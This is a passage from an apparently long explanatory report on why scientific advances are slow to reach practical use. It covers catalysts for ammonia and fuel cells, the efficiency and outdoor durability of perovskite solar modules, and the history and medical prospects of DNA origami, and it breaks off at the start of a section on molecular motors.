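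The nitride may also work because nitrogen molecules can pick up hydrogen on its surface before they split, whereas the volcano plot for ammonia assumes that they split first. *A comparative analysis of the mechanisms of ammonia synthesis on various catalysts* (2021) calculated that this route is easier when the molecule settles where the surface is missing a nitrogen atom.

Cobalt–molybdenum has not replaced iron in industrial ammonia synthesis. *Structures and ammonia synthesis activity of hexagonal ruthenium iron nitride phases* (2024) describes the industrial process as using iron catalysts and treats finding a good catalyst for lower temperatures and pressures as an unsolved problem. A ruthenium catalyst has reached commercial plants, but BP began developing it in the 1970s, well before the work on cobalt–molybdenum.

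### Platinum–yttrium

Platinum–yttrium is a clearer case of a catalyst chosen using theory. A hydrogen fuel cell makes electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen into water. The oxygen reacts slowly, so that side of the cell needs more platinum, which is expensive. The ideal catalyst would bind oxygen about 0.2 electronvolts more weakly than platinum does.

*Alloys of platinum and early transition metals as oxygen reduction electrocatalysts* (2009) used calculations to look for stable alloys that were likely to be more active than platinum. The researchers then tested two of them as solid metal electrodes. Platinum–scandium was 1.5 to 1.8 times as active as platinum, and platinum–yttrium was 6 to 10 times as active.

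A fuel cell needs the alloy as tiny particles on carbon, which were hard to make because yttrium reacts much more readily than platinum. Researchers produced very active particles without carbon in 2014, but the X-ray laboratory SSRL noted that they still had no chemical method for making large amounts. The first solid evidence of the alloy on carbon came in 2016. Schwämmlein and colleagues (2018) made it by heating the ingredients to 1,200 °C in hydrogen, but the catalyst had so little active surface that it was only about as active per gram of platinum as an ordinary catalyst.

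Campos-Roldán, Chattot and colleagues (2024) tested a newer version in *Deciphering the Atomic-Scale Degradation of Carbon-Supported Platinum–Yttrium Nanoalloys*. The table compares this version with the 2014 particles. In each test, researchers repeatedly raised and lowered the voltage to imitate ageing.

| Catalyst | Initial activity (amperes per milligram of platinum) | Activity lost |
|---|---|---|
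| Platinum–yttrium without carbon, 2014 | 3.05 | 64% after 9,000 cycles |
| Platinum–yttrium on carbon, 2024 | 0.58 | 35% after 30,000 cycles |
| Ordinary platinum on carbon, 2024 | 0.23 | 44% after 30,000 cycles |

Campos-Roldán and colleagues describe the gap between the particles with and without carbon as discouraging. Their alloy was still about three times as active as ordinary platinum after ageing (0.38 against 0.13). These tests used acid at 25 °C, but the fuel cells normally run at 60 to 95 °C, so the advantage might not last as long in a car.

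The 2009 prediction that the alloy would be durable was based on how strongly platinum and yttrium bind to each other. In acid, however, yttrium near the surface dissolves and leaves a layer of platinum behind. A thin layer is useful because the alloy underneath squeezes the platinum atoms together, which makes them bind oxygen less strongly. During the ageing test, the layer grew to six to eight atoms thick and the squeezing eased. By the team's calculation, the alloy then bound oxygen only about 0.02 electronvolts more weakly than platinum did, a tenth of the ideal difference, which helps to explain its disappointing performance.

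In January 2026, 17 years after the prediction, Chen and colleagues described platinum alloys with cobalt and iron as widely used, and warned that metals like yttrium often leach out in acid. A related alloy, platinum–calcium, may do better. *Intermetallic Platinum-Calcium Alloy Breaks the Activity-Stability Trade-Off in Fuel Cell* reports that it kept 81% of its activity after 30,000 cycles in practical fuel cells.

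Theory can also help chemists choose which experiments to do. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Fast Learning Collaboration with BasCat leads to Discovery* (2024) describes a search for additives to a catalyst that turns propane into propylene, an ingredient of plastics. The institute's theorists, working with a joint laboratory of BASF and university researchers, took a few weeks and fewer than 100 experiments to find a mixture that rivalled catalysts developed over decades. Those few weeks cover only the discovery. Engineers would also need to know how long the catalyst lasts before using it in a factory. Bosch's team could find this out for its own catalysts only by running each test for a long time.

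## Why do perovskite solar cells still lag behind their record efficiencies?

The best perovskite solar cells converted 3.8% of the light falling on them into electricity in 2009 and 28.0% in 2026, which almost matches the best silicon cell. But the 2026 cell was only about 2 millimetres across. Panels big enough for a roof convert about 20%, and nobody knows whether they will last for decades, as buyers expect silicon panels to. Seventeen years after the first demonstration, it is still debatable whether anyone has made a reliable product.

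### The material and its records

The perovskites in solar cells are crystals with the formula ABX₃. B is usually lead, and X is a halide (an ion of iodine, bromine or chlorine). B and X form a framework, and A is a larger positive ion that sits in its gaps. A can be caesium or a small organic ion such as methylammonium or formamidinium.

A cell contains a perovskite film less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Light frees electrons in the film and leaves behind positively charged vacancies called holes. A layer on one side of the film collects the electrons, and a layer on the other side collects the holes. The electrons then flow through an external circuit to rejoin the holes.

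Manufacturers can coat the perovskite film onto glass as a liquid and crystallise it below 150 °C. *The long road to outdoor stability* (Patiño López, Rivera Botia et al., 2026) calls perovskites "soft crystalline materials" because little energy holds the crystal together. This weak bonding lets the crystal form easily but also makes it prone to breaking down.

The record efficiency of perovskite solar cells rose from the 3.8% that Miyasaka's group reported in 2009 to 27.3% in 2025 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *Report on the relevance of perovskite module outdoor ageing performance*, 2025). A perovskite cell from Hainan University reached 28.0% (pv magazine, *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance*, 2026). A cell with one light-absorbing material can reach about 33% at most (Perovskite-Info, *SolaEon reports 27.87% efficiency for single-junction perovskite solar cell*). The Chinese manufacturer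 LONGi set the silicon record, 28.29%, in September 2026 (Bellini, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*).

Tandem cells with a perovskite layer on top of silicon can exceed the 33% limit. The perovskite absorbs the bluer light and lets the redder light through to the silicon. Oxford PV held the record at the end of 2020, at 29.52% (PV Tech, 2020, *Oxford PV pushes tandem SHJ/perovskite cell conversion efficiency to record 29.52%*). LONGi reached 33.9% in November 2023 and 35.5% by July 2026 (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*).

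### Why larger modules perform worse

A module is a panel of connected cells sealed together. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) describes the largest perovskite module in the table below, which comes from the Chinese company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales. The two mid-sized modules come from Renshine, another Chinese company, and pv magazine's *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficiency for large-area perovskite solar modules* covers them.

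| Device | Area | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Perovskite cell (Hainan University) | 0.05 cm² | 28.0% |
| Perovskite module (Renshine) | 810 cm² | 24.0% |
| Perovskite module (Renshine) | 0.72 m² | 22.0% |
| Perovskite module (UtmoLight) | 2.81 m² | 19.6% |
| Silicon cell (LONGi) | 140 cm² | 28.1% |
| Silicon module (LONGi) | 1.9 m² | 26.4% |

Perovskites lose more than 8 percentage points of efficiency between cell and module, while silicon loses less than 2. Silicon manufacturers make cells individually, so they can test each one and leave out the bad ones. Perovskite manufacturers usually coat the whole sheet of glass at once, so any flaw stays in the module.

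An even film is harder to make over a larger area because the liquid has to dry and crystallise at the same rate everywhere. Fewer electrons get out of the film where it is uneven, and pv magazine's *Korean scientists build mini perovskite solar module with 22.56% efficiency* (2026) says that unevenness also makes the module less stable.

A single wide cell would also waste much of its power as heat, because the transparent front electrode resists the flow of current. Manufacturers therefore use lasers to cut the film into narrow strips and connect them in series. The modules that Zhang and colleagues tested had 52 strips, each 6.3 millimetres wide, and the cuts took up about 3% of the area. The same current passes through every strip, so one poor strip can limit the others.

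Some of the apparent loss comes from how companies measure area. In October 2026 UtmoLight and the university reported 23.5% for a module on a square of glass 30 centimetres across (Heynes, *UNSW and UtmoLight set 23.5% efficiency record for large-area perovskite solar submodule*). That figure is based on 676 of the 900 square centimetres, excluding the edges. Over the whole square, the efficiency would be about 17.7%. The 19.6% for the 2.81 m² module is based on its full area, so the larger module did better by this measure.

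Record modules also outperform typical ones. Renshine made 150 modules of 0.72 m², and their average output of 144 watts works out to an efficiency of 20.0%, compared with 22.0% for the best. UtmoLight's 19.6% comes from a 300-second continuous test at Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar institute, and nobody has published a certificate for it. In June 2026 the company exhibited a product of the same size rated at 500 watts, or 17.8%.

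### How a cell degrades

Methylammonium lead iodide, one of the earliest and least stable solar perovskites, shows most of the ways in which a cell can fail.

Moisture breaks down the perovskite crystal. Water molecules enter the crystal, bond to it and loosen its framework. More water then dissolves the methylammonium iodide and leaves lead iodide, a yellow solid that absorbs much less sunlight. Manufacturers keep water out by sealing the cell between two sheets of glass. Zhang and colleagues kept sealed modules at 85 °C and 85% humidity for 3,000 hours and saw little loss, so good seals appear to work.

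Heat breaks methylammonium down into gases, and if these escape, lead iodide is again left behind. Replacing methylammonium with formamidinium and caesium makes the crystal more resistant to heat. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of perovskite in their outdoor modules.

Ultraviolet and violet light create defects in the perovskite film that trap electrons before they can leave it. Holes can also turn iodide ions into iodine, which drifts away and leaves gaps in the crystal. The perovskite in tandem cells usually contains both iodide and bromide, which tend to separate into different regions under long illumination, lowering the voltage. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes an additive that slows this separation in a tandem of perovskite and organic materials. The cell still lost 10% of its efficiency in 625 hours of continuous light.

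Halide ions can hop into neighbouring gaps in the crystal, and they hop faster when it is warm or lit. The cell's own electric field pushes them towards the layers that collect charge, where they pile up and make it harder for electrons and holes to get out. Some ions reach the metal electrode and corrode it.

Part of this damage is reversible, because ions can drift back in the dark. A cell's efficiency therefore depends on how much light it has recently received, so a test started after a cloudy week may give a different result from one started after a sunny week.

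Each process can speed up the others. Light creates gaps, ions move through them, and water or heat can more easily attack the places the ions leave. The perovskite can also react with the layers next to it. UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales removed a common nickel oxide layer from their 23.5% module partly because of such reactions.

### What happened to modules outdoors

Outdoor tests are rare. Patiño López and colleagues found that researchers had published results for more than 43,000 perovskite devices between 2015 and 2025, most of them without stability data. A separate literature search found only about 60 publications with outdoor tests.

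The European Union's Joint Research Centre ran one of the few independent tests of large modules. It mounted two modules of 0.72 m² on fixed, south-facing racks in northern Italy from June 2024 to June 2025. Both came from the same production batch and had an initial indoor efficiency of 14.1%. TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules* reports that one fell from about 15% outdoors to about 12%, while the other fell below 7%. According to *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* (2026), the researchers left the worse module out of further analysis, so their findings on how temperature affects output come only from the better one. Two modules are too few to estimate a typical lifetime, but the test shows that modules from the same batch can degrade at very different rates.

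Zhang and colleagues got a much better result. Several of them work for Microquanta, the Chinese company that made the modules. They installed 20 modules, each 30 by 40 centimetres, in the humid subtropical city of Quzhou in April 2021 and took them down once a year to measure them indoors. After three years, the modules' average efficiency had fallen by less than half a percentage point from its starting value of 15.94%, a relative loss of 2.83%. The better module in Italy lost about 20% of its starting efficiency in one year.

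The yearly indoor measurements are the strongest part of Microquanta's evidence. The data on electricity output are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues give the three-year decline in the performance ratio (actual output divided by expected output) as 0.78% in one place and 2.47% in another. The ratio also stayed above 100%, which may mean that the expected output was too low.

In the longest outdoor test that Patiño López and colleagues found, Remec and others left sealed cells in Berlin for four years. The cells lost about 2% of their efficiency over the first two summers and 15% over all four years. Their efficiency was up to 30% lower in summer than in winter, and they recovered some of the loss each winter. Someone who tested them only from spring to autumn could have mistaken this seasonal drop for permanent damage.

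Climate also affects how long perovskite cells last. In one comparison, the layers of sealed devices separated within weeks in Cyprus and Israel but had not separated after two and a half years in Germany.

The government-funded PACT centre in the United States tested about 650 perovskite modules in the five years to 2025 (Hicks, 2025, *Perovskite Experts at NREL, Sandia Push for Outdoor Tests To Validate Durability*). PACT tests modules in Colorado and New Mexico and counts the days until a module's daily efficiency stays below 80% of its initial value for three usable days in a row (PACT's *Results and Data*). The better module in Italy lasted about a year by roughly this standard. Tim Silverman, one of the scientists involved, said in 2025 that the field did not yet have "very long-lasting devices" in outdoor tests.

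### How much time does an accelerated ageing test save?

Nobody wants to wait 25 years to find out whether a panel lasts 25 years. Researchers therefore use accelerated ageing tests, which put the panel under harsher conditions than normal use to reveal slow failure sooner. If heat drives a single process, a test at temperature T₂ speeds it up, compared with normal use at T₁, by a factor of:

F = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

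Here Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier the process has to overcome. k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin.

Suppose a panel normally operates at 25 °C (298 K) and researchers test it at 85 °C (358 K). If the energy barrier to degradation is 0.6 electronvolts, the panel degrades about 50 times as fast in the test, so 1,000 hours of testing represent 5.7 years of use. If the barrier is 0.4 electronvolts, it degrades only about 14 times as fast, and the same test represents just over 1.5 years. Researchers can estimate the barrier by testing at several temperatures, but a small error in the estimate greatly changes the predicted lifetime.

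Operating temperature also affects how fast the modules age. The modules in Italy reached about 60 °C in summer. With a barrier of 0.6 electronvolts, an hour at 60 °C does as much damage as nearly 12 hours at 25 °C. A few hot months could therefore account for most of a year's ageing.

The formula becomes less reliable when more than one process degrades the panel. Suppose a panel loses 10% of its efficiency in 1,000 hours at 85 °C. A process with a higher barrier causes 9 points of that loss, and one with a lower barrier causes 1 point. At 25 °C, the first process is 50 times slower but the second is only 14 times slower, so the second causes 29% of the damage instead of 10%. The test is then equivalent to 4.5 years at 25 °C, but a researcher who had noticed only the first process would have calculated 5.7 years.

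That example assumes that the two processes add up. In a real panel, heat might first weaken a seal, which would then let in water and speed up the damage partway through. High temperatures can also start reactions that hardly happen in normal use. A panel kept at 85 °C never cools at night, so the test misses the recovery in the dark and the repeated expansion and contraction that pull layers apart.

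Researchers project long lifetimes from short tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a group that tested caesium lead iodide cells at 110 °C and projected a lifetime of more than 51,000 hours, nearly six years, at 35 °C.

Zhang and colleagues tried to calibrate a different test against their outdoor results. They exposed modules to intense ultraviolet and violet light at 65 °C for 14 days and concluded that this was equivalent to about two years outdoors in Quzhou. The equivalence is rough, because sunlight there delivers the same ultraviolet dose in 12 to 15 months, yet the modules lost 3.14% of their efficiency in the test, more than they lost in three years outdoors. By extending the test, the team estimated that the modules would take about nine years to lose 10%. If they kept losing 0.7% a year, as in their second and third years outdoors, it would take about 13 years.

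The calibration doesn't carry over to other perovskites either. Modules made with methylammonium lead iodide lost about 70% of their efficiency after half the dose, although similar modules had kept about 98% of theirs after 27 days outdoors. The comparison is inexact because the outdoor modules received much less ultraviolet light, but Zhang and colleagues warn that each new composition needs its own calibration.

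### Are perovskite panels on sale?

Some companies already sell perovskite panels. UtmoLight's first production line, which can make 150 megawatts of panels a year, has supplied commercial projects in several Chinese provinces, according to pv magazine's *UtmoLight pushes perovksite PV module efficiency to 18.1%* (2025). In February 2025 the company opened a factory in Wuxi with a capacity of about a gigawatt. Capacity doesn't measure how many panels a company sells or how well they last. Early buyers may also accept risks that the owner of an ordinary solar farm would not, so sales don't prove that the panels are reliable, just as they didn't for Moli Energy's batteries.

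### Is durability nearly solved?

Renshine's results from August 2026 support the optimistic view. The company treated its films with a lead-based additive that repels water and repairs defects. After 1,300 hours of damp heat, its modules lost 2% of their efficiency, compared with 39% for modules with an older type of additive. Renshine's modules also kept 96% of their efficiency after 2,200 hours of operation and 95% after an ultraviolet test, and they passed IEC 61215, the international standard for solar modules. Microquanta's data suggest that good results can continue outdoors. If its modules kept losing 0.7% a year, they would have about 82% of their original efficiency after 25 years, which might be enough to compete with silicon if they were cheap.

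Sceptics reply that nobody has observed a perovskite panel for close to 25 years. Laura Schelhas, PACT's deputy director, says one 1,000-hour test cannot show that a panel will last 35 years. Renshine's 2,200 hours, if the light was as strong as full sun, amount to less than two years of sunshine in Quzhou. Passing the standard is also weak evidence that a panel can withstand damage from light, because the standard was written for silicon. Zhang and colleagues point out that it requires an ultraviolet dose of only 15 kilowatt-hours per square metre, which Quzhou receives in three or four months.

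People in the industry have been too optimistic about stability before. In December 2016, the chief executive of Oxford PV, a British company developing tandem cells, said, "Long-term stability is not an issue anymore" (pv magazine, *Australian researchers produce 12% efficient, 16cm2 perovskite PV cell*). About eight years later, modules from a single batch in Italy aged at very different rates.

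The evidence supports the claim that some well-sealed modules can work outdoors for several years, but the sceptics have the better case on whether panels will last for decades. The newest modules may well be better than those in the field tests, since Microquanta's date from 2021. But any change to the film, the additives or the neighbouring layers could introduce a new way to fail, so an older design's outdoor record is only partial evidence of how long its replacement will last. PACT's scientists therefore recommend putting modules outdoors as early as possible, finding out why they fail, and using the findings to design both the next module and a faster test for the same fault.

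## What has DNA nanotechnology delivered since 1982?

DNA structures are far easier to design than catalysts or perovskite films. By 2006 a researcher could draw a new shape, order the strands and see the result in little more than two weeks. Laboratories now use DNA structures as research tools, but nobody has turned one into an approved medicine. When the biochemist Nadrian Seeman proposed building with DNA in 1982, he wanted to hold proteins in a crystal so that X-rays could reveal their structures. Researchers have not achieved this either.

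### Why DNA shapes are easy to design

A strand of DNA is a chain built from four chemical bases, A, T, G and C. A pairs with T, and G pairs with C, so two strands with matching sequences wind around each other into a double helix. Even a stretch of eight bases has 65,536 possible sequences (4⁸), so a designer can give every strand in a structure its own place to bind. The helix has nearly the same shape whatever its sequence, with a full turn about every 10.5 base pairs, or 3.6 nanometres, so the designer can work out where each strand will end up.

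A DNA designer knows in advance which pieces should bind, whereas the chemists who designed captopril had to guess the shape of the cleft they were trying to fill. William Shih of Harvard says that pen and paper are enough to design a DNA structure, which he calls "a pretty unique property among materials" (quoted in Nahas, *Fighting Tumors with DNA Origami*).

An ordinary double helix can only form a line. To build anything else, researchers need branched junctions, where strands leave one helix and join another so that three or more helices meet. Four-armed junctions form in cells when DNA molecules exchange pieces, but the branch point slides because the arms have matching sequences, which lets base pairs break on one arm and re-form on another. As *The biological applications of DNA nanomaterials* explains, designers can stop this by making the arms' sequences as different as possible.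 An arm can also end in a few unpaired bases, called a sticky end, which attach it to any arm with complementary unpaired bases.

### Seeman's crystal

Many proteins will not form the orderly crystals that crystallographers usually need. *Interfacing DNA nanotechnology and biomimetic photonic complexes* describes Seeman's proposal to join branched DNA into a three-dimensional crystal lattice that would hold the proteins in position, so they would not need to crystallize on their own.

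| Year | Result | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Four-armed junction that does not slide | 1 |
| 1991 | DNA cube | 9 |
| 1998 | Flat, two-dimensional crystals | 16 |
| 2006 | DNA origami | 24 |
| 2009 | Three-dimensional origami; designed three-dimensional crystals | 27 |
| 2012 | Container that opens when it meets chosen proteins | 30 |
| 2018 | Origami device that clots tumour blood vessels in mice | 36 |
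| 2022 | Origami rotary motor | 40 |
| 2025 | Designed crystals used to study a small DNA junction | 43 |

The first junctions were too floppy to build with. Seeman's group made versions with up to 12 arms, but could not predict the angles between them. According to *Bottom-Up Self-Assembly Based on DNA Nanotechnology*, the solution was the double crossover, in which two helices lie side by side and exchange strands at two points. This structure was stiff enough to use as a tile in the 1998 crystals.

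The 2009 crystals finally gave Seeman a three-dimensional lattice, but it did not hold proteins. Li, Siraj and colleagues (2025) say in *Crystallographic Study of DNA T‐Junction via Crystal Engineering* that the original goal of using such lattices to study large biological molecules "remains elusive". To achieve it, the gaps in the crystal must be large enough for the guest molecules, every guest must sit in the same position, and the crystal must be orderly enough to give a clear X-ray pattern.

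Li and colleagues tried an easier case, in which the guest was a T-shaped DNA junction built into the lattice. When they moved the junction along by one base pair, its side arm rotated by 28° to 54°, compared with the 34° expected from the twist of the helix. They could therefore predict roughly where the arm would point, but the resolution was only 6 to 7 ångströms, several times the distance between bonded atoms. Other researchers have used designed crystals to study small molecules that bind to DNA. Biologists can now determine many protein structures without crystals by imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope, so a working version of Seeman's lattice would be less valuable than it would have been in 1982.

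### How DNA origami folds

Early DNA shapes consisted of many short strands that had to bind to one another. If a mixture contained too much of one strand and too little of another, many shapes came out incomplete. Researchers therefore expected to build complicated shapes in stages and purify them along the way, losing material each time. If each of ten stages kept 80% of the material, only 11% would remain.

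*Folding DNA to create nanoscale shapes and patterns* (Rothemund, 2006) described DNA origami, a method that needs only one stage. In it, 200 to 250 short strands, called staples, fold one long strand, called the scaffold. The scaffold was a loop of 7,249 bases from the virus M13. Rothemund chose it because it was cheap and pure, according to Rothemund Lab's *DNA origami*.

The designer fills the outline of the shape with parallel helices and runs the scaffold back and forth through all of them, so that it forms one of the two strands in every helix. A computer program works out the staples, which form the other strand. A typical staple has 32 bases that match parts of the scaffold on three neighbouring helices, and it pulls those helices together when it binds. To make the shape, a researcher mixes the strands in salty water, heats them to 95 °C and cools them over about two hours.

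The program must also account for the twist of the helix. Staples usually cross between helices every one and a half turns, which is 15.75 base pairs, but a strand can't cross partway through a base. The program rounds this up to 16, which puts each crossing about 9° out of line, and arranges the crossings so that the strains balance.

Rothemund counted a shape as well formed if it had no hole or dent wider than 15 nanometres. The shapes were about 100 nanometres across.

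| Shape | Well formed | Structures examined |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 90% | 40 |
| Triangle, improved design | 88% | 78 |
| Disk with three holes | 70% | 90 |
| Star, uncut scaffold | 63% | 43 |
| Square | 13% | 45 |
| Star, cut scaffold | 11% | 70 |
| Triangle, first design | under 1% | 199 |

The square and the first version of the star needed an open scaffold instead of a loop. Rothemund suspected that cutting the loop, or removing the enzyme used to cut it, had broken some strands elsewhere. The first triangle bent easily and stuck to other triangles because its three sides were rectangles joined at the corners by single bonds. In the improved design, the sides had slanted ends that met at the corners, and staples held the corners together.

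Even the rectangles typically had a few holes 5 to 10 nanometres wide, though the microscope's tip may have made some of them. Combining shapes was harder. When Rothemund tried to join six triangles into a hexagon, fewer than 2% of the structures were complete.

### Why did origami take 24 years?

Much of what Rothemund needed was available long before 2006. Other researchers had published the sequence of his scaffold in 1985, and Seeman's group had described the double crossover by 1993. The rest of the delay could be because synthetic DNA was expensive, because nobody had thought of using a scaffold, or because few people were working on the problem.

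A set of staples for one shape cost about $1,500 in 2006. Synthetic DNA had been more expensive in earlier decades. If it had cost ten times as much in the mid-1990s, a set would have cost $15,000. A well-funded laboratory could have paid that for one promising experiment, but perhaps not for many failed ones. Researchers also mistakenly believed that they needed highly purified strands, which cost about 50 times as much per molecule even in 2006.

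Rothemund names this as one of three beliefs that had held back the use of scaffolds. The other two were that designers had to choose sequences carefully to avoid unwanted binding, and that they had to mix the strands in exactly equal amounts. All three were sensible rules for many earlier structures, but origami worked without them. The virus's DNA tends to stick to itself more than a random sequence would. The staples contained a few per cent of incomplete strands, and their measured concentrations were off by at least 10%. When the staples and scaffold were mixed in equal amounts, fewer than 1% of structures were rectangles, whereas nine copies of each staple per scaffold worked about as well as 100.

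Rothemund explains that a staple can push aside an incorrect pairing. It first binds to a few free bases next to the incorrect pairing, then replaces that pairing one base at a time. Each correctly placed staple also holds the scaffold in position for the next. The staples bind to the scaffold and not to one another, so extra copies do no harm.

The scaffold idea developed in steps. Other researchers had already used long strands to organise tiles into lines, and in 2004 Shih and two colleagues folded a strand of 1,700 bases into an octahedron. Work on DNA motors, published from 2000 onwards, had convinced Rothemund that staples might displace wrong pairings. But this displacement resembles the sliding of natural junctions, which Seeman had set out to prevent in 1982, so someone might have thought of it earlier.

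There is less evidence about the size of the field. Gerhard's *Coming Into the Fold* calls it a "fledgling field" in the 1980s and 1990s, and Seeman coauthored the papers on the double crossover, the cube and the 1998 crystals. In such a small field, a mistaken belief could easily have gone untested for years.

The most important cause of the delay, at least from the mid-1990s, seems to be that nobody had thought of DNA origami. Once Rothemund had the idea, the design program took him three months of work. Each shape then took about a week to design, a week for a company to synthesise, a few hours to fold and about two days to photograph well. A better designer might have reached origami perhaps ten years earlier, if the DNA had been affordable and somebody had been willing to try an experiment that broke the usual rules.

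### Origami as a laboratory tool

Designing origami soon became easier still when Shawn Douglas at Harvard wrote caDNAno, a program that the Rothemund Lab describes as the standard tool. Researchers then began to make origami that moves.

Suzuki (2026), in *DNA Origami-Based Drug Delivery and Cell Manipulation*, describes a container that Douglas and others reported in 2012, a hinged tube with antibodies inside and DNA locks holding it shut. One strand of each lock is an aptamer, a piece of DNA that binds to a particular protein. When the aptamer binds to that protein on a cell, it separates from its partner strand and the lock opens. A tube with two different locks opens only if both proteins are present, so it performs a simple logical operation.

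In 2022 researchers in Munich reported a DNA origami rotary motor, much larger than the synthetic motors chemists make from single small molecules. An alternating electric field keeps its arm turning in one direction. It works under a microscope, but nobody has yet put it to practical use.

The most reliable uses of DNA origami are simpler. Microscopists use it as a ruler, attaching fluorescent dyes at known distances and checking whether their microscope can tell the dyes apart. The German company GATTAquant sells these rulers, which only have to keep their shape on a glass slide in a suitable solution.

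Biologists also use origami to find out how the spacing of molecules affects cells. In one experiment that Suzuki describes, researchers attached copies of an immune-suppressing protein to DNA sheets. Copies about 200 nanometres apart suppressed immune cells more than closely packed ones. In another, peptides about 5 nanometres apart best triggered a receptor that makes cells kill themselves. Meghan Morrissey, a cell biologist, told Nahas that she was more excited about using origami to discover how therapies should work than about origami therapies themselves.

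### Has origami reached patients?

DNA origami does not appear to have entered human trials by December 2026, although it has treated cancer in mice. The device used in the mice, from 2018, was a tube carrying thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot. The Scientist's *DNA Robots Target Cancer* explains that researchers attached the thrombin to a flat sheet and joined the sheet's long edges with DNA fasteners, which opened when they bound to a protein associated with tumours. According to Lab Manager's *Cancer-Fighting Nanorobots Programmed to Seek and Destroy Tumors*, clots appeared in all the tumour's vessels within three days. The tumours disappeared in three of eight mice with melanoma, and median survival rose from 20.5 to 45 days.

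DoriVac, a vaccine from Shih's group, has been tested more extensively. It is a block of DNA with fragments of a tumour or virus on one face and an adjuvant, which alerts the immune system, on the other. Boettner reports in *DNA origami-based vaccines toward safe and highly-effective precision cancer immunotherapy* that the team tried spacing the adjuvant molecules 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 7 nanometres apart and found that 3.5 worked best. Nahas reports that none of the mice vaccinated in advance developed tumours, compared with 40% of those given a version with loose adjuvant. In mice that already had tumours, DoriVac alone extended life by only a few days, but combined with another immune therapy it cleared the tumours in every mouse.

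The group published results for DoriVac against viruses in 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *DNA origami vaccine (DoriVac) nanoparticles improve both humoral and cellular immune responses* (Zeng, Young and colleagues, 2025), reports tests with peptides from three viruses. Mice given the SARS-CoV-2 version produced antibodies that reduced infection by a harmless stand-in for the virus. The HIV and Ebola versions produced only modest antibody responses, which did not block their stand-in viruses. Zeng and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the choice of peptides, because computer predictions suggested that the immune system would recognise the HIV and Ebola ones less well.

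The researchers also tested the SARS-CoV-2 version of DoriVac on a chip that holds human immune cells and imitates a lymph node. It substantially increased the activation of T cells, which help fight infection, in samples from two of the three donors. A version with the virus's whole spike protein produced responses in mice similar to those from the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. In the opening summary of *Building protection against infectious diseases with nanostructured vaccines*, Boettner calls this a human immune response, but later makes clear that the comparison was in mice. None of these experiments tested whether DoriVac protects people from disease.

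Shih told Nahas that he planned to test DoriVac in people, and the company DoriNano is now trying to bring it into clinical use. But the Wyss Institute's *DoriVac* page still describes the evidence as preclinical. Another company, DNA Nanobots, is developing origami for gene therapy. Pulse 2.0's *DNA Nanobots* reports that the company had raised $3.5 million and needed another $1.5 million before it could begin the studies required for a first human trial. Such announcements are weak evidence about when a trial will start, because the company may still have to raise money, complete safety studies and get permission.

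### What still stands in the way?

Enzymes in the body cut up DNA. Origami is especially vulnerable because the DNA's backbone has a small break wherever two staples meet, and enzymes can start there. Suzuki describes several ways to protect it. Researchers can seal the breaks with another enzyme, but this enzyme can't easily reach the inside of a dense block. They can also use chemicals or ultraviolet light to bond the strands together, or coat the whole structure.

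One coating made DNA origami up to 1,000 times as resistant to the enzymes in blood serum, but only modestly increased its bioavailability in mice. How well a coating protects origami in a test tube is therefore a poor guide to how long the origami will last in an animal. The body may also clear it from the blood, and cells that take it in often trap it in compartments where it can't work.

Until recently, researchers could not easily tell whether origami in an animal was still intact, because they usually tracked it with fluorescent dyes, which can keep glowing after the structure has fallen apart. *Resolving DNA origami structural integrity and pharmacokinetics in vivo* (Wang, Rocamonde-Lago and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that needs only one microlitre of blood. It joins the ends of neighbouring staples, which is possible only if the structure still holds them side by side, and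 then counts the joined pairs. It can detect concentrations as low as about six structures per microlitre.

Wang and colleagues used the method to follow origami breaking down in the blood of mice and to test a protective coating. In a two-layer barrel, the inner helices lasted longer than the outer ones, so a designer could put the most important parts inside. The method came 20 years after the first origami, so earlier designers had much less information about which parts failed first. It still cannot measure origami inside cells, where many proposed drugs would have to work.

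Immune reactions are another risk. AZoLifeSciences' *DNA Origami Vaccine Scaffolds Sharpen Immune Targeting Against HIV* (2026) describes 2024 work that found no antibody response to a vaccine's DNA scaffold. This is encouraging because antibodies against the scaffold could make repeated doses less effective. But Suzuki warns that immune reactions depend on the DNA's sequence, shape, dose and coating, so one good result does not show that every design is safe. Vaccines may be the easiest medical use, since they need some immune activation and can work in lymph nodes near the injection, while a cancer drug may have to travel through the blood without setting off an immune reaction.

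Manufacturers would also have to make origami cheaply and consistently. Foresight Institute's *Scaffolded DNA origami improvements advance DNA nanotechnology* names the length of the M13 scaffold and the cost of staples as limits on larger structures, though researchers have since greatly eased both limits. Attaching a drug or vaccine can introduce new faults. Most of the HIV and Ebola versions of DoriVac stuck together in pairs, possibly because their peptides repelled water. A coating or extra bond that keeps enzymes out of a container may also stop its locks from opening, so researchers have to test the protection and the locks together.

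## Have artificial molecular motors reached useful function?

No artificial molecular motor appears to be in a commercial product as of December 2026. Chemists have built motors much smaller than the DNA origami one, including a molecule with 17 non-hydrogen atoms. Some of these motors keep turning in one direction, and large numbers of them can shrink a piece of gel. Related molecules have stored data in a chip and joined amino acids in a chosen order, though ordinary chips and chemistry do both more reliably.

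### Shuttles, switches and motors

Many of these machines are rotaxanes. A rotaxane is a ring-shaped molecule threaded on an axle, with a bulky group at each end to stop the ring from slipping off. If the ring can move between two places on the axle, chemists call the molecule a shuttle.

A shuttle can work as a switch, which moves between two states. When a switch returns to its first state, it undoes any mechanical work it did on the way out, so a lever it had bent would spring back. A motor repeats its motion in the same direction, so each cycle can add to the work of the last. It could, for example, wind a string tighter with every turn.

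| Year | Result | Years since 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Jean-Pierre Sauvage links two ring-shaped molecules | 0 |
| 1991 | Fraser Stoddart's rotaxane shuttle | 8 |
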